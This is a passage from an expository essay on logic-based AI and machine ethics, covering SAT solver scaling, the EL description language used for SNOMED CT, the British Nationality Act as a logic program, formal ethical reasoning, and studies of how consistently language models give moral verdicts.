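NIKL offered some support for their view. Its classification method took exponential time in the worst case but was quick in practice, and the inferences it missed had not seemed to matter. But Doyle and Patil attributed the speed to the large number of undefined concepts, which left the program with little to compare. A richer language would turn many of those into definitions and give the program more work, so NIKL's speed is weak evidence that a richer system would be fast too. They observed that nobody had shown in detail that restricted languages had the higher expected utility, but they didn't measure it for richer languages either.

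### Where the hard formulas are

Researchers could study typical difficulty more directly with satisfiability, the problem of marking each of a set of statements true or false so that a set of conditions is met. In *Understanding CDCL Solvers via Scalability Studies and Proofdoors*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) credit two groups, one led by Cheeseman and the other by Mitchell and including Levesque, with finding that how hard a randomly generated problem is depends mainly on the number of conditions per statement.

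In the usual experiment, researchers build each condition by choosing three statements at random, negating some of them at random, and joining them with "or". Each condition rules out one assignment in eight. For example, "*p* or not *q* or *r*" rules out those in which *p* is false, *q* is true and *r* is false. With 50 statements, there are about 10¹⁵ assignments before any are ruled out.

- With 100 conditions, about 1.8 billion assignments survive on average, so a program soon finds one.
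- With 400 conditions, the chance that any assignment survives is less than one in a hundred million. A program usually runs into a contradiction after a few guesses, which lets it reject many assignments at once.
- With about 215 conditions, or 4.3 per statement, roughly half of all formulas have a solution. A program often has to make many guesses before it finds out that they can't work.

The hardest random formulas cluster around that last ratio, and most of those well away from it are easy. But a knowledge base isn't a random formula, and the ratio is a poor guide to how hard a formula is when people write it for a purpose.

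### How solvers handle large formulas

Programs that solve satisfiability problems, called SAT solvers, improved greatly around 2000. The main advance was a way of learning from failed guesses. Suppose a solver guesses that *p* is true, makes ten unrelated guesses, and then guesses that *q* is true. Now one condition requires *r* to be true and another requires it to be false. An older solver would undo its last guess and go on, and could run into the same contradiction for each of the 1,024 combinations of the ten unrelated guesses. A modern solver traces the contradiction back to *p* and *q* and adds a new condition that they can't both be true, so it never tries that pair again.

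Modern solvers routinely handle industrial formulas with millions of statements. In an experiment called the Time Leap Challenge, researchers ran 20-year-old solvers on new computers and new solvers on 20-year-old computers, and found that better algorithms had contributed more to this progress than better hardware. The kind of problem that expert systems dealt with is small by current standards. In his lecture slides *Modern SAT Solving*, Fichte gives the example of car repair diagnosis, with about 100 statements and 200 conditions.

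Mathematicians have used solvers on problems with too many cases to try one by one. One such problem is whether you can colour the numbers from 1 to 7,825 red or blue so that no three numbers with *a*² + *b*² = *c*², such as 3, 4 and 5, all have the same colour. There are 2⁷⁸²⁵ colourings, a number with 2,356 digits. According to the blog post *how hard really is sat* (2016), three researchers ruled out all of them by combining known SAT methods with rules of thumb for this problem. The proof took up about 200 terabytes, and a program can check it.

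The complexity theorems are about how solving time grows with problem size, which such successes don't show. Zhang and colleagues measured this growth for 766 designs from a standard collection used to test hardware verification programs. For each design, they generated up to 100 formulas to check whether the circuit could reach a faulty state after one step, two steps and so on. They then fitted a curve to the solving times.

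| Growth of solving time | Modern solver (designs) | Older method without learning (designs) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 333 | 169 |
| Polynomial, but faster than linear | 268 | 272 |
| Exponential | 148 | 236 |
| Unclear | 17 | 89 |

The modern solver's time grew exponentially for about a fifth of the designs. These growth rates were fitted to a limited range of sizes, so they don't prove how the time would grow beyond it. Zhang and colleagues also turned off some of the solver's usual shortcuts to study its core method. Still, the exponential cases came from the same collection as the linear ones, and no obvious feature of the formulas distinguished them. The number of conditions per statement, which matters a lot for random formulas, was about the same in both groups.

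Zhang and colleagues think the difference depends on how much information the solver must carry forward from one step of the circuit to the next. If a few learned conditions can summarize all the earlier steps, each new step adds about the same amount of work, but if the summary grows exponentially, the work does too. Their measurements fit this explanation, but many of the calculations ran out of time, especially for the exponential designs.

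They also shuffled formulas from the linear group by reordering the conditions and swapping "true" and "false" for a few statements, neither of which affects whether a formula has a solution. The solver then took 738% longer on average, so it had evidently relied on the order in which the formulas were written as well as on their logical content.

### A restricted language for medicine

Description languages like those Levesque and Brachman studied also found practical use, especially in medicine. SNOMED CT is a clinical vocabulary that hospitals use to record diseases, findings and treatments consistently. Many of its concepts have descriptions in logic, and a program uses these to work out which concepts fall under which others.

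Almost all of SNOMED CT fits into a family of languages called EL. An author can join descriptions with "and", and can say that something is related to at least one thing of a given kind, as in "a disease located in a kidney". Basic EL has no "or", "not" or "all". Kazakov, Krötzsch and Simančík, in *The Incredible ELK*, explain that reasoning in EL takes polynomial time even with several useful additions. One addition lets an author state how relations combine, which makes the following inference possible:

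1. A nephrotic disease is a disease located in a nephron, one of the kidney's filtering units.
2. Every nephron is part of a kidney.
3. Anything located in a part of something is also located in the whole.
4. A kidney disease is any disease located in a kidney.

From the first three statements, a program can infer that a nephrotic disease is located in a kidney. By the fourth, it is a kidney disease. Doyle and Patil had asked for a way to give a program this very principle about parts and wholes. EL with its usual additions handles some of their other medical examples too:

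| Example | Difficulty in the restricted languages of the 1980s | What EL allows |
|---|---|---|
| Treatable disease | Programs ignored facts outside the definitions | A program can infer that a disease is treatable from a statement that it has a treatment |
| Person at risk for infection | The definition uses "or" and refers to itself | A program can recognise people at risk, but an author can't state that nobody else is |
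| Essential hypertension | The definition uses "not" | An author still can't define it |

So some of the gaps that Doyle and Patil found were faults of particular languages and not a necessary price of speed.

Polynomial time alone would not have made EL practical. SNOMED CT has about 300,000 concepts, and Kazakov and colleagues calculate that comparing every pair at a millisecond each would take more than 2.8 years. Their program, ELK, instead starts from the statements written in the ontology and derives only the relations that follow, about 5 million, or less than 0.01% of those possible. On a computer with four processor cores, ELK took as little as five seconds.

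Other programs for EL took longer, and general-purpose programs, which also accept "or" and "not", had more trouble. Every EL program could classify the EL version of OpenGALEN, a medical knowledge base with only about 23,000 concepts, but none of the general-purpose programs available at the time could. *Logical Gene Ontology Annotations (GOAL)* reports a smaller difference between the two kinds of program on a knowledge base about genes.

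| Knowledge base | Program | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNOMED CT | ELK | 5 seconds | Kazakov and colleagues |
| SNOMED CT | Snorocket, also for EL | 25 seconds | Kazakov and colleagues |
| SNOMED CT | CEL and jcel, also for EL | About 10 minutes | Kazakov and colleagues |
| Gene annotations | ELK | 2.7 seconds | *GOAL* |
| Gene annotations | Pellet, general-purpose | 41 seconds | *GOAL* |
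| Gene annotations | HermiT, general-purpose | 62 seconds | *GOAL* |

In another test, researchers added a million descriptions to SNOMED CT, and the fastest program classified the expanded vocabulary in 42 seconds. Speed is useful because SNOMED CT keeps changing. The US National Library of Medicine's *SNOMED CT International Edition* (2026) lists monthly releases.

People are still building new knowledge bases in EL. *Supporting Cybersecurity Risk Management for Medical Devices via the SECUMAN Ontology* (2026) describes one for the security of medical devices. *Expanding the Human Ancestry Ontology to include under-represented populations and ethnicities* (2026) describes another, which covers human ancestry and ethnicity for labelling biological data. Its developers had been using HermiT, but this became impractical as the knowledge base grew. They switched to ELK and had to rewrite some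 of their descriptions to fit its smaller language. They kept a few statements that ELK doesn't support, because these concerned only the hierarchy of geographical locations and had little effect on the reasoning.

### Whether these successes refute the theorems

A defender of Levesque and Brachman can say that the theorems would lead us to expect all of this. EL is fast because it leaves out some logical constructs, and the ancestry project had to give up some expressive power to get that speed. The paper *MORe* notes that a program for a restricted language is guaranteed to classify a knowledge base completely only if the whole knowledge base stays within that language. SAT solvers accept any set of plain statements, but they do well on formulas with a helpful structure and can still take exponential time on others.

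This defence works for the theorems, but less well for the advice Levesque and Brachman drew from them. SAT solvers became useful without restricting "and", "or" and "not", and without a worst-case guarantee. Restricting a description language may not always be necessary either. In initial tests described by SNOMED International, a general-purpose program called Konclude was about as fast as programs for EL when it classified a version of SNOMED CT with "not" and "all" added. The tests don't show how Konclude would perform if authors used the extra operators heavily. If they used them only occasionally, the result would fit Doyle and Patil's suggestion that a language can allow risky operators in small amounts.

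Engineers in the 1980s had none of these programs, so slow reasoning may have held back logic-based AI more then than it would now. Exact calculation was already impractical on the QMR network of diseases and findings, for example. But if slow reasoning had been the main obstacle to common sense, we might expect the new solvers to have removed it. Engineers have used them to check circuits and software and to make plans, while common sense has remained a research problem. Delgrande and colleagues wrote in 2023 that researchers arguably still don't know how to fully represent and reason with simple statements like "birds normally fly but penguins don't."

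This is only suggestive, because many researchers had moved to statistical methods by the time the fast solvers arrived. SAT solvers also work on plain statements, whereas common sense involves individuals, time and exceptions, which can make reasoning much harder.

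## Whether ethics can be written as rules

MYCIN's builders had to get the rules of medicine out of doctors one by one. Legislators write their rules down, often as a general rule followed by exceptions, so law looks easier to put into logic than medicine was. Morality has no official text, but people often state moral norms in a similar form, for example that lying is wrong unless it prevents serious harm. In both law and ethics, though, someone has to decide whether a word such as "harm" applies to a particular case.

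### A nationality law as a program

In July and August 1983 Fariba Sadri, a student at Imperial College London, translated about 50 of the 73 pages of the British Nationality Act 1981 into rules, without help from a lawyer. In *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986) explain that they chose this Act partly because it was fairly self-contained and no case law had built up around it. They wrote it as about 500 Horn rules, extended to allow "not" in their conditions.

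Slightly simplified, one of the rules is that a person acquires British citizenship on date *y* if:

- the person was born in the United Kingdom on *y*;
- *y* is on or after 1 January 1983, when the Act came into force; and
- on *y*, a parent of the person was a British citizen or was settled in the United Kingdom.

To find out whether someone called Peter was a citizen, the program worked backwards through such rules. Like MYCIN, it printed questions, here about his birth and his father, and showed the reasons for them on request.

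The translation still took trial and error. Under the Act, a man was the father only of his legitimate children, but a child could become legitimate when the parents married. So "parent of" had to become "parent of, on a given date" in every rule that used it. Sergot and colleagues found that once there were hundreds of rules, it was largely a matter of luck whether a change was easy.

The Act's rule on abandoned babies caused a more interesting problem. A newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom counts as born there to a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". The program normally treated as false anything it could not establish. If nobody knew who the parents were, it would conclude that neither qualified, treat the contrary as shown, and refuse citizenship, which is the opposite of what the Act intends. Sergot and colleagues avoided this by having the program consider the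 parents' status only after someone had identified both.

Sergot and colleagues also found a gap in the law while working on this rule. If someone later traces the parents and neither qualifies, the reason for the child's citizenship disappears, but the Act made no provision for that. The researchers thought encoding a law could help its drafters find such problems before it came into force.

Starting from a text also made rules easier to maintain. *Hierarchical formalizations* (Routen and Bench-Capon, 1991) gives the example of a British pension for people who were over pensionable age (65 for men, 60 for women) on 5 July 1948. If a knowledge engineer had asked an expert in August 1978 who qualified, the expert might have replied, "men over 95 and women over 90". That rule would have been wrong within a year, because the next people to reach those ages had been too young in 1948. A rule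 copied from the statute would have stayed correct.

Routen and Bench-Capon also warn against generalising from the Nationality Act. The program worked so well partly because of special features of that Act. For other laws, they describe the same approach as only a first approximation to a practical system. They knew of nobody who claimed that legal reasoning was only deduction from a statute.

### Vehicles in the park

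The Act uses phrases such as "good character", "reasonable excuse" and "sufficient knowledge of English" without defining them, and Sergot and colleagues didn't try to define them either. They proposed that the program assume such a condition holds and mention it in the answer, as in "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character." This is honest, but it leaves the hardest part of some cases to the user. COHUBICOL's *The British Nationality Act as a logic program* (2022), an assessment by a research project on computational law, points out that only courts or tribunals can settle the meaning of such terms with authority, and they may disagree with the user.

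Legal philosophers say that rules have an "open texture", meaning that it's unclear whether they apply in some cases. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, gives the example of a rule against taking vehicles into a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it's unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart argued that people can communicate with a general word only if it has a core of clear cases, and that there will always be a "penumbra" of debatable cases around that core. Deduction can't settle the debatable cases, because the dispute is over whether the rule's condition is met. Someone has to take responsibility for deciding, and Hart thought that a good decision depends on some idea of what the law ought to be.

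A longer definition doesn't remove the penumbra of unclear cases. If a park authority bans vehicles and defines a vehicle as anything with wheels and a motor, it settles the case of roller skates but now has to decide whether to allow electric wheelchairs and motorised toys.

The legal theorist Lon Fuller doubted that rules were reliable even in their core cases. As Schauer (2008) recounts, Fuller asked what should happen if patriots wanted to mount a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in the ordinary sense, but applying the rule to it seems odd. A default would let a program make an exception for memorials, but only after someone had thought of them and written the exception.

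Medicine has vague terms too, but whether a patient has bacterial meningitis doesn't depend on what a doctor calls it, and a laboratory can often find the bacteria. In law, a court's ruling that a toy car is a vehicle helps to make it one for legal purposes, and a programmer can add that ruling as a new rule. Ethics has neither a laboratory test for "harm" nor a court whose decision everyone must accept.

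### Obligations in logic

Ordinary first-order logic has no symbol for "ought", so researchers encoding duties often use deontic logic, which adds one. The simplest versions have trouble with duties that arise when someone breaks another duty. Suppose that you ought to keep your promise, and that if you break it you ought to apologise. One might translate the second duty as "it ought to be the case that if you break your promise, you apologise". In these logics, anything that follows from an obligatory statement is also obligatory. Logicians count an "if" statement as true whenever its condition is false, so "if you break your promise, you laugh about it" follows from "you keep your promise". The logic therefore implies that it ought to be the case that if you break your promise, you laugh about it, just as it does for apologising.

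In *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019) avoid this problem by using a deontic logic with a separate operator for what ought to be done in a given situation. They define it inside higher-order logic, which allows statements about properties as well as about things. This lets them use existing software to check proofs and search for counterexamples. For instance, the software confirmed that their logic doesn't imply that whatever is true ought to be true.

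They used it to check an argument by the philosopher Alan Gewirth, who tried to derive human rights from the mere fact that people act for purposes. Its main steps are:

1. I act for a purpose that I have freely chosen.
2. I therefore regard this purpose as good.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose at all.
4. My freedom and well-being are therefore necessary goods, at least for me.
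5. I therefore have a right to them.
6. Every agent who acts for purposes therefore has a right to freedom and well-being.

The word "I" refers to whoever is speaking, so the encoding also has to track the speaker. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller found some minor flaws in the argument, fixed them, and showed that the repaired version is valid. Its premises could still be false, but the proof helps a critic say exactly where the argument goes wrong. For example, a critic might accept that people need freedom but deny that needing something gives them a right to it.

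The proof also doesn't specify which actions damage someone's well-being. A machine that had to obey Gewirth's principle would need that information from its designers or another program. It would also have to recognise people as agents, which the mathematician András Kornai assumed when he proposed using the principle to keep advanced AI safe.

Selmer Bringsjord's group at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute has applied a related logic to robots. It has operators for knowledge, belief, desire and obligation, all tied to particular times. Bringsjord and Giancola (2019), in *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us*, a set of lecture slides, include a formal account of akrasia, or acting against one's own judgement. In an invented example, a robot has a recorded duty to protect a prisoner and a competing goal to strike him. It counts as akratic if:

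- striking the prisoner rules out protecting him, and the robot has this on record;
- the goal overrides the duty, and the robot strikes him because of the goal; and
- the robot later records that it should have protected him instead.

Engineers can use such a definition to look for designs that would allow this kind of failure. But the definition can't detect a robot that harms the prisoner when nothing in the robot's knowledge base counts the act as harm, because that robot violates no recorded duty.

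The slides also describe a layered design meant to save time. A fast, shallow layer checks each situation and passes it on only if it seems to need ethical reasoning. The next layer looks for a similar past decision, and if that doesn't produce a confident answer, a slower layer uses the full logic. If the shallow layer misses a possible harm, the other layers never run, much as MYCIN gave no warning that cholera was outside its field.

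### Testing a plan against principles

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, take their principles from moral philosophy and propose to settle the factual questions with surveys or machine learning. They object to learning the principles from people's behaviour, because how people act doesn't show how they ought to act.

In their scheme, a machine's options are action plans, each of which consists of an action and the reasons for it. One principle, which goes back to Kant, is that the reasons must still make sense if everyone acts on them. Write C(*a*) for the reasons that apply to agent *a*, A(*a*) for the action, and ⇒ for "treats as a sufficient reason for". The plan passes only if *a* can rationally believe that the following is possible:

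∀*x* (C(*x*) ⇒ A(*x*)) ∧ C(*a*) ∧ A(*a*)

Suppose the designer of a self-driving ambulance wants it to use its siren and lights whenever they would get it to its destination sooner. The test works like this:

1. The reason, C, is that the siren and lights would shorten the journey. The action, A, is using them.
2. The designer imagines that every ambulance follows this plan on every trip, including trips that aren't emergencies.
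3. Researchers find out how other drivers would react. If most of them would start ignoring sirens, the siren would no longer shorten the journey.
4. The reason then fails as soon as everyone acts on it, so the plan is unethical.

The survey supplies the fact about drivers, but the designer still chooses the wording of the plan. If the designer adds that someone's life is in danger, the plan can pass, as it should. But a designer could instead add that it is the last Friday of the month, and that plan might pass too, because other drivers would probably still respect sirens if ambulances misused them once a month. Kim and colleagues try to prevent this by requiring the most general set of reasons that the agent takes to justify the action. That works only if somebody states those reasons honestly, and a machine has only the reasons that its designers or its training supply.

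Another of Kim and colleagues' principles, respect for autonomy, judges an action by whether it is compatible with other people's plans rather than by whether it causes harm. Suppose a pedestrian runs in front of a car that has another car close behind it. If the driver doesn't brake, the pedestrian will be killed or badly hurt, which is incompatible with almost any plan the pedestrian could have. If the driver brakes, the car behind might still stop in time. Kim and colleagues conclude that the driver should brake, and that a safe stop only has to be possible, even if it is improbable.

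This is a sensible answer here, but the test has the kind of sharp cutoff that caused trouble in medicine. If the vehicle behind were a crowded bus with only a slim chance of stopping, the test would apparently still favour braking, because it asks whether a safe stop is possible and not how likely it is. Kim and colleagues also have a principle of maximising total benefit, but they apply it only to actions that have passed the other tests. In the braking case only one action passes, so they never compare the expected injuries. (Where the benefit principle does apply, the program has to compare every action available, which could take a lot of computation.)

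### Learning from cases

The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson tried to get principles from examples instead. In their best-known dilemma, a patient refuses a treatment, and a health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Ethicists rated how strongly each option satisfied or violated three duties: to avoid harm, to do good and to respect the patient's autonomy. They gave the right answer for some versions of the dilemma, and a program searched for a rule that fitted those answers. The rule it found was that the worker should try again if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause some harm or give up a large benefit.

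The program learned how to weigh the duties, which people often find hard to state. But it didn't have to recognise harm, because the ethicists had already scored each option for it. Kim and colleagues mention the Andersons' approach and object that professional ethicists are not reliable judges, since experiments suggest their intuitions are as open to bias as other people's.

Lanzarone and Gobbo (2008), in *Is Computer Ethics Computable?*, assume that the general rules are already written and use precedents to interpret the vague words in them. They borrow an example from Hart in which two fathers teach their sons to take off their hats in church. One states a rule, while the other takes off his own hat and tells his son to do the same. The first son may find words in the rule unclear, and the second has to guess which details of his father's behavior matter.

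A variation on the park rule shows how their method works. Suppose the program starts with the rule that anything with an engine and a seat is a vehicle, and the fact that a petrol engine is an engine. A court then bans Ann's moped, which has a petrol engine and a seat. The program uses its background rules to explain why the moped is a vehicle, drops the details about Ann, and keeps the rule that anything with a petrol engine and a seat is a vehicle. It can extend this rule to electric scooters only if whoever wrote the background rules has stated that electric motors and petrol engines count as interchangeable here. That person has therefore made the disputed decision, even though the rule seems to come from the precedent.

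Lanzarone and Gobbo also wrote a short program about injuring and lying. It counts an action as wrong if it causes damage, unless the agent has an acceptable reason and the response is not disproportionate. They tried it on five agents:

| What the agent did | What the agent was reacting to | The program's result |
|---|---|---|
| Injured someone | A gentle invitation | Wrong |
| Injured someone | A physical attack | Not wrong |
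| Injured someone | A verbal insult | Wrong |
| Lied | A true accusation | Wrong |
| Lied | A false accusation against a friend whose life was at stake | Not wrong |

The answers are reasonable, but Lanzarone and Gobbo had supplied nearly all the moral judgement. They entered as facts that injuring and lying cause damage, that damage is bad, and that violent self-defence is disproportionate to a verbal insult. The program doesn't use the last of these facts. Lanzarone and Gobbo present the insult as a case where self-defence fails as an excuse because the response was excessive. But the printed program doesn't include insults among the things that can excuse an injury, so it never checks whether the response was excessive.

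They conclude that ethics can't be reduced to a finite list of axioms and therefore isn't computable in general, although part of it may be. This doesn't follow, because a theory that needs infinitely many axioms can still be computable. For example, in first-order logic with only the equals sign, it takes infinitely many axioms to state that there are infinitely many things, yet a program can correctly decide whether any sentence in that language follows from them. Ethics may still be impossible to compute, but showing this would take a different argument.

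### The dispute over codifying morality

Some philosophers think that no set of rules could capture what a good person understands. In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), John McDowell argued that however carefully someone wrote a moral code, cases would turn up in which applying it mechanically seemed wrong. He drew on Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of a pupil who learns to add 2, continues correctly up to 1,000, and then writes 1,004 and 1,008, believing that he is going on in the same way. The teacher can offer a further rule, but the pupil may misunderstand that as well. McDowell concluded that even in arithmetic, consistent practice depends on a shared sense of what counts as going on in the same way, so a consistent moral outlook need not have a formula behind it.

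Jonathan Dancy defends a more radical view called moral particularism. He argues that a fact can be a reason for an action in one case and no reason, or even a reason against it, in another. If you borrow a book from a friend, you normally have a reason to return it. But if you learn that he stole it from a library, Dancy thinks you have no reason to return it to him. This goes further than saying that rules have exceptions, because on Dancy's view the reason to return the book is absent, not outweighed. If he is right, the Andersons' method has a problem, since it assumes that violating a given duty always counts against an action.

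Defenders of principles can reply that the original principle was badly stated. If it says to return borrowed things to their rightful owner, the library case is no longer an exception. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge similarly argued that principles can include the conditions under which a fact is a reason. A particularist will answer that there is always another condition to add, which is the qualification problem McCarthy illustrated with his rowboat. Neither side can easily prove its claim about all possible cases. For a program with a limited task, it may be enough for the listed conditions to cover most cases and for a person to check the rest, as Digital's employees did with XCON.

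Incomplete rules can still be useful. Kim and colleagues note that even particularists accept that people use rules in moral reasoning, and Fuenmayor and Benzmüller value explicit principles because people can examine them and a system can use them to justify its decisions. Sergot and colleagues, for example, found a gap in a statute by writing it as rules, and anyone who reads Lanzarone and Gobbo's program can spot the fact it never uses. Some AI companies now write constitutions for language models partly so that people can read and criticise the principles. But it is easier to check what someone has written than to notice what they left out, and a reader may be no better than the author at thinking of cases like the war memorial.

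### What the programs have been tested on

Most of these projects demonstrated a method, and there is little evidence of how well they work. Sergot and colleagues tried their program on a limited number of real and hypothetical people. Their small computer had room for only about 150 of the 500 rules, and they had not yet moved the full set to a larger machine when they published. They never meant the program to become a fully working system.

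The ethical programs have been tested even less on cases their designers did not choose. Kim and colleagues report no working system, and Lanzarone and Gobbo give only small examples of their own. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller checked an argument but were still planning experiments with virtual agents. Bringsjord's group used two real robots in a scenario designed to induce them to break the principles of just war. The Andersons put one of their principles into a small robot that reminded people to take their medicine, but this was also a demonstration on a task the Andersons had chosen.

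None of these programs seems to have had a blind trial like MYCIN's, on difficult cases picked by an outsider. Such a trial would be harder to design for ethics. MYCIN received a written summary of each patient, and most entries, such as age and test results, could be recorded without judging which treatment was best. If a summary for an ethical program describes an act as harmful or a response as disproportionate, whoever wrote it has already made much of the moral judgement. A fair trial would have to give the program and the human experts the same plain account of what happened. It could also test McDowell's prediction, because the judges could look for answers that follow correctly from the rules but still seem wrong.

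## Whether learned moral judgement handles exceptions and unclear cases

A program that follows written moral rules needs people to anticipate the exceptions, and often to decide beforehand whether an act counts as harm. A learned ethical reasoner, a system whose moral judgements come from training on data, does not need this preparation. It gives a verdict on a case described in ordinary words, even one nobody foresaw. This could remove much of the brittleness of expert systems. But its verdicts can still be unreliable, because they may depend on something with no moral importance, such as which option comes first in the question. Tests of language models suggest that this happens often, mainly in unclear cases.

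### Railton's case for learning

In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, the philosopher Peter Railton (2020) argues that machines could become sensitive to ethical concerns in much the same way as children do. He means that they could learn to reliably detect the ethically relevant features of situations, actions, people and outcomes, and respond to them appropriately. He doubts that anyone could program this ability in as a set of principles. Philosophers still disagree about the fundamental principles, and even an agreed principle doesn't settle what counts as a harm in a particular case, or when circumstances have changed so much that a promise no longer binds. He thinks people learn to make these judgements from long experience.

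Railton compares ethics with language. Many researchers once thought that children must be born with a grammar, because they seemed to get too little instruction to learn one. Later programs learned much of the structure of language from large amounts of text, using general learning methods and no hand-written grammar rules. He suggests that similar methods might learn the ethically relevant structure of human interaction. He also cites evidence that three- and four-year-olds in a range of cultures resist a rule from someone in authority if they think it is unfair or too harmful, and give that as their reason. These children recognise an exception that the person who made the rule didn't teach them.

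The comparison with language is weak in one respect, because nearly everyone can be wrong about a moral question, while a sentence that nearly all speakers accept is grammatical. Railton accepts this in *Peter Railton on Moral Learning and Metaethics in AI Systems* (2020), a Future of Life Institute podcast interview. He says that average moral opinion was very different two or three hundred years ago, so ethics for AI can't be reduced to "opinion sampling". An AI system also needs some way to criticise and correct the opinions it learns from.

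Railton supports his account of moral judgement with polls of students in his ethics lectures. He asked them about cases in which a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless someone acts in a way that kills one other person.

| Case | Action | Usual answer | Trust in a roommate who did this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | Divert the trolley onto a side track, where it hits one worker | About 80% would act | Mostly unchanged |
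| Loop | Divert it onto a track that loops back, where only the body of one large worker stops it | About 80% would act | Mostly unchanged |
| Wave | Wave the five off the track, which also brings another worker onto it | 70–90% would act | Mostly unchanged |
| Footbridge | Push a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path | About 75% would not act | Mostly lower |
| Beckon | Beckon to a large man so that he steps in front of the trolley | 60–70% would not act | Mostly lower |

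It is hard to find a simple rule that fits all five. A rule against using a person's death as a means to save others doesn't fit Loop, where the worker's death is the means and most students would still act. Some psychologists think people object to Footbridge because it involves killing with physical force, but most students also reject Beckon, which involves no force. Railton explains the verdicts by saying that people imagine what kind of person would do such a thing, and the answers about trust divide the cases in the same way as the verdicts. If he is right, moral judgement draws on a lot of knowledge about people, which a program might learn but which would be hard to write as rules.

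Railton calls the polls only suggestive, since they were hardly controlled experiments. He could show the class its overall answers on a screen, so students may have influenced one another, and those who had just rejected an action may have reported less trust to be consistent. Some answers also changed over several years. The share who would program a self-driving car to sacrifice its passenger to save five pedestrians rose from 35% to 65%. Even if the polls are right about people, they don't show that a program trained on text would judge the same way, and Railton says he has no expertise in how to build one.

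### Delphi and early tests of exceptions

Delphi was an early attempt to teach a machine everyday moral judgement from examples. Jiang and colleagues trained it on 1.7 million judgements about ordinary situations (*Can Machines Learn Morality?*, 2021). They took these judgements unchanged from several existing collections, for which paid online workers had supplied them. One collection consisted of short stories that put an action in context. A system can learn from such examples that people accept an action in one situation and condemn it in another, without anyone stating the difference as a rule.

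Jiang and colleagues presented their data as a description of people's moral views, not as a standard of right and wrong. Talat and colleagues replied in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) that this defence fails once a system judges new cases itself, because its judgements create and reinforce norms. Even a perfectly representative sample would be useful only for describing what people think.

This objection is mainly about the system's authority, but it also applies to exceptions. If most of the workers overlooked a good reason to make an exception, training would reward Delphi for overlooking it too. Any set of examples also covers some people's views better than others'. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI’s moral compass*, reports a study in which language models overestimated the moral concerns of people in Western countries and underestimated those of people elsewhere. A learned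 system can have gaps where it saw few examples, just as an expert system has gaps where nobody wrote a rule, but the learned system will usually still produce a fluent answer.

Jin and colleagues studied exceptions to moral rules directly in 2022. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) reports that structured moral reasoning brought a language model's answers closer to people's in their study, particularly in cases where people allow an exception. This was encouraging, but agreement with people on a set of cases doesn't show whether a model would give the same verdicts if those cases were described differently.

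### Changing the description but not the case

Consistency tests keep the facts of a case the same and change something that shouldn't matter. If a model rates an action as wrong in one version and acceptable in another, at least one verdict is mistaken, so the test can reveal an error even when nobody knows the right answer.

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tested four models on 2,939 disputes from an internet forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The models were GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, all released in 2024 or 2025. Each had to blame the narrator, the other party, both or neither, or decline to give a verdict. Another model rewrote the disputes, and two people who checked 100 of the new versions agreed that all of them kept the original conflict.

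| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| None: asking the same question three times | 8.3% |
| Removing a sentence, or changing or adding a trivial detail | 7.5% |
| Adding a remark meant to sway the verdict | 10.8% |
| Retelling the story from another point of view | 24.3% |
| Moving the instructions to a separate message | 22.5% |
| Asking for the explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Asking for free advice, with no list of verdicts | 55.0% |

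Trivial edits had no more effect than asking the same question again. The effect of changing the point of view is harder to interpret, because some of the changes in verdict may be reasonable. Someone describing their own quarrel may leave out awkward facts, so a careful reader might trust a neutral narrator more. A verdict that changes because the same instructions are moved is much harder to defend.

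The 55% for free-form advice probably overstates the problem. Another program sorted the advice into the five categories, and two people doing the same task agreed only 66% of the time. About a fifth of the free-form answers also blamed nobody because they gave no verdict, which may be a sensible response to a one-sided account of a quarrel.

In one of the disputes, a man questions his girlfriend's decision to drink tea because caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models found nobody at fault. When Van Nuenen and Sachdeva replaced his closing question about whether he had behaved badly with "I don't think I did anything wrong here," those three models blamed him. The new sentence adds no information about what he did, though it might make a human reader less sympathetic to him too.

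Newer models may cope better with rewording. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5 on ten pairs of cases, where each pair described the same case in different words. Each model gave matching verdicts on nine or ten of the pairs. The study is small, and its single author wrote the cases himself, so the true rate of changed verdicts could still be fairly high. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that any rewording can overturn a current model's verdict.

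### Reversing the order

The order of the two options in a question seems to matter more. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) gave five models pairs of short descriptions of moral violations and asked them to choose the worse one. Each violation broke one of seven moral principles, such as fairness, loyalty or not causing physical harm. The models were GPT-5.2, Llama 4 and versions of Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok.

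Wasson and colleagues wanted to know whether a model's choices fit any ranking of the principles. If a model treats A as worse than B, and B as worse than C, it should also treat A as worse than C. Logicians call this property transitivity. If the model instead treats C as worse than A, no scale of wrongness *u* can account for its choices, since that would require

*u*(A) > *u*(B) > *u*(C) > *u*(A).

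The descriptions came in six groups of different severity, and the researchers presented every pair in both orders. This made 12 sets of choices for each model and 60 in all. In 36 of the 60, the choices fitted a single ranking when the model had to favour the higher-ranked violation at least half the time. When it had to do so at least 90% of the time, only 8 sets fitted, and 6 of those came from GPT-5.2.

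Wasson and colleagues compared the two orders for each group and model. In 26 of 30 comparisons, reversing the order changed the ranking or the way the choices failed to fit one. That figure makes the models look less stable than they are, because seven principles can be ranked in 5,040 ways and even swapping two neighbouring principles counts as a change. But some changes were large, such as in one group where physical harm went from the worst violation to the second least serious in Grok's choices.

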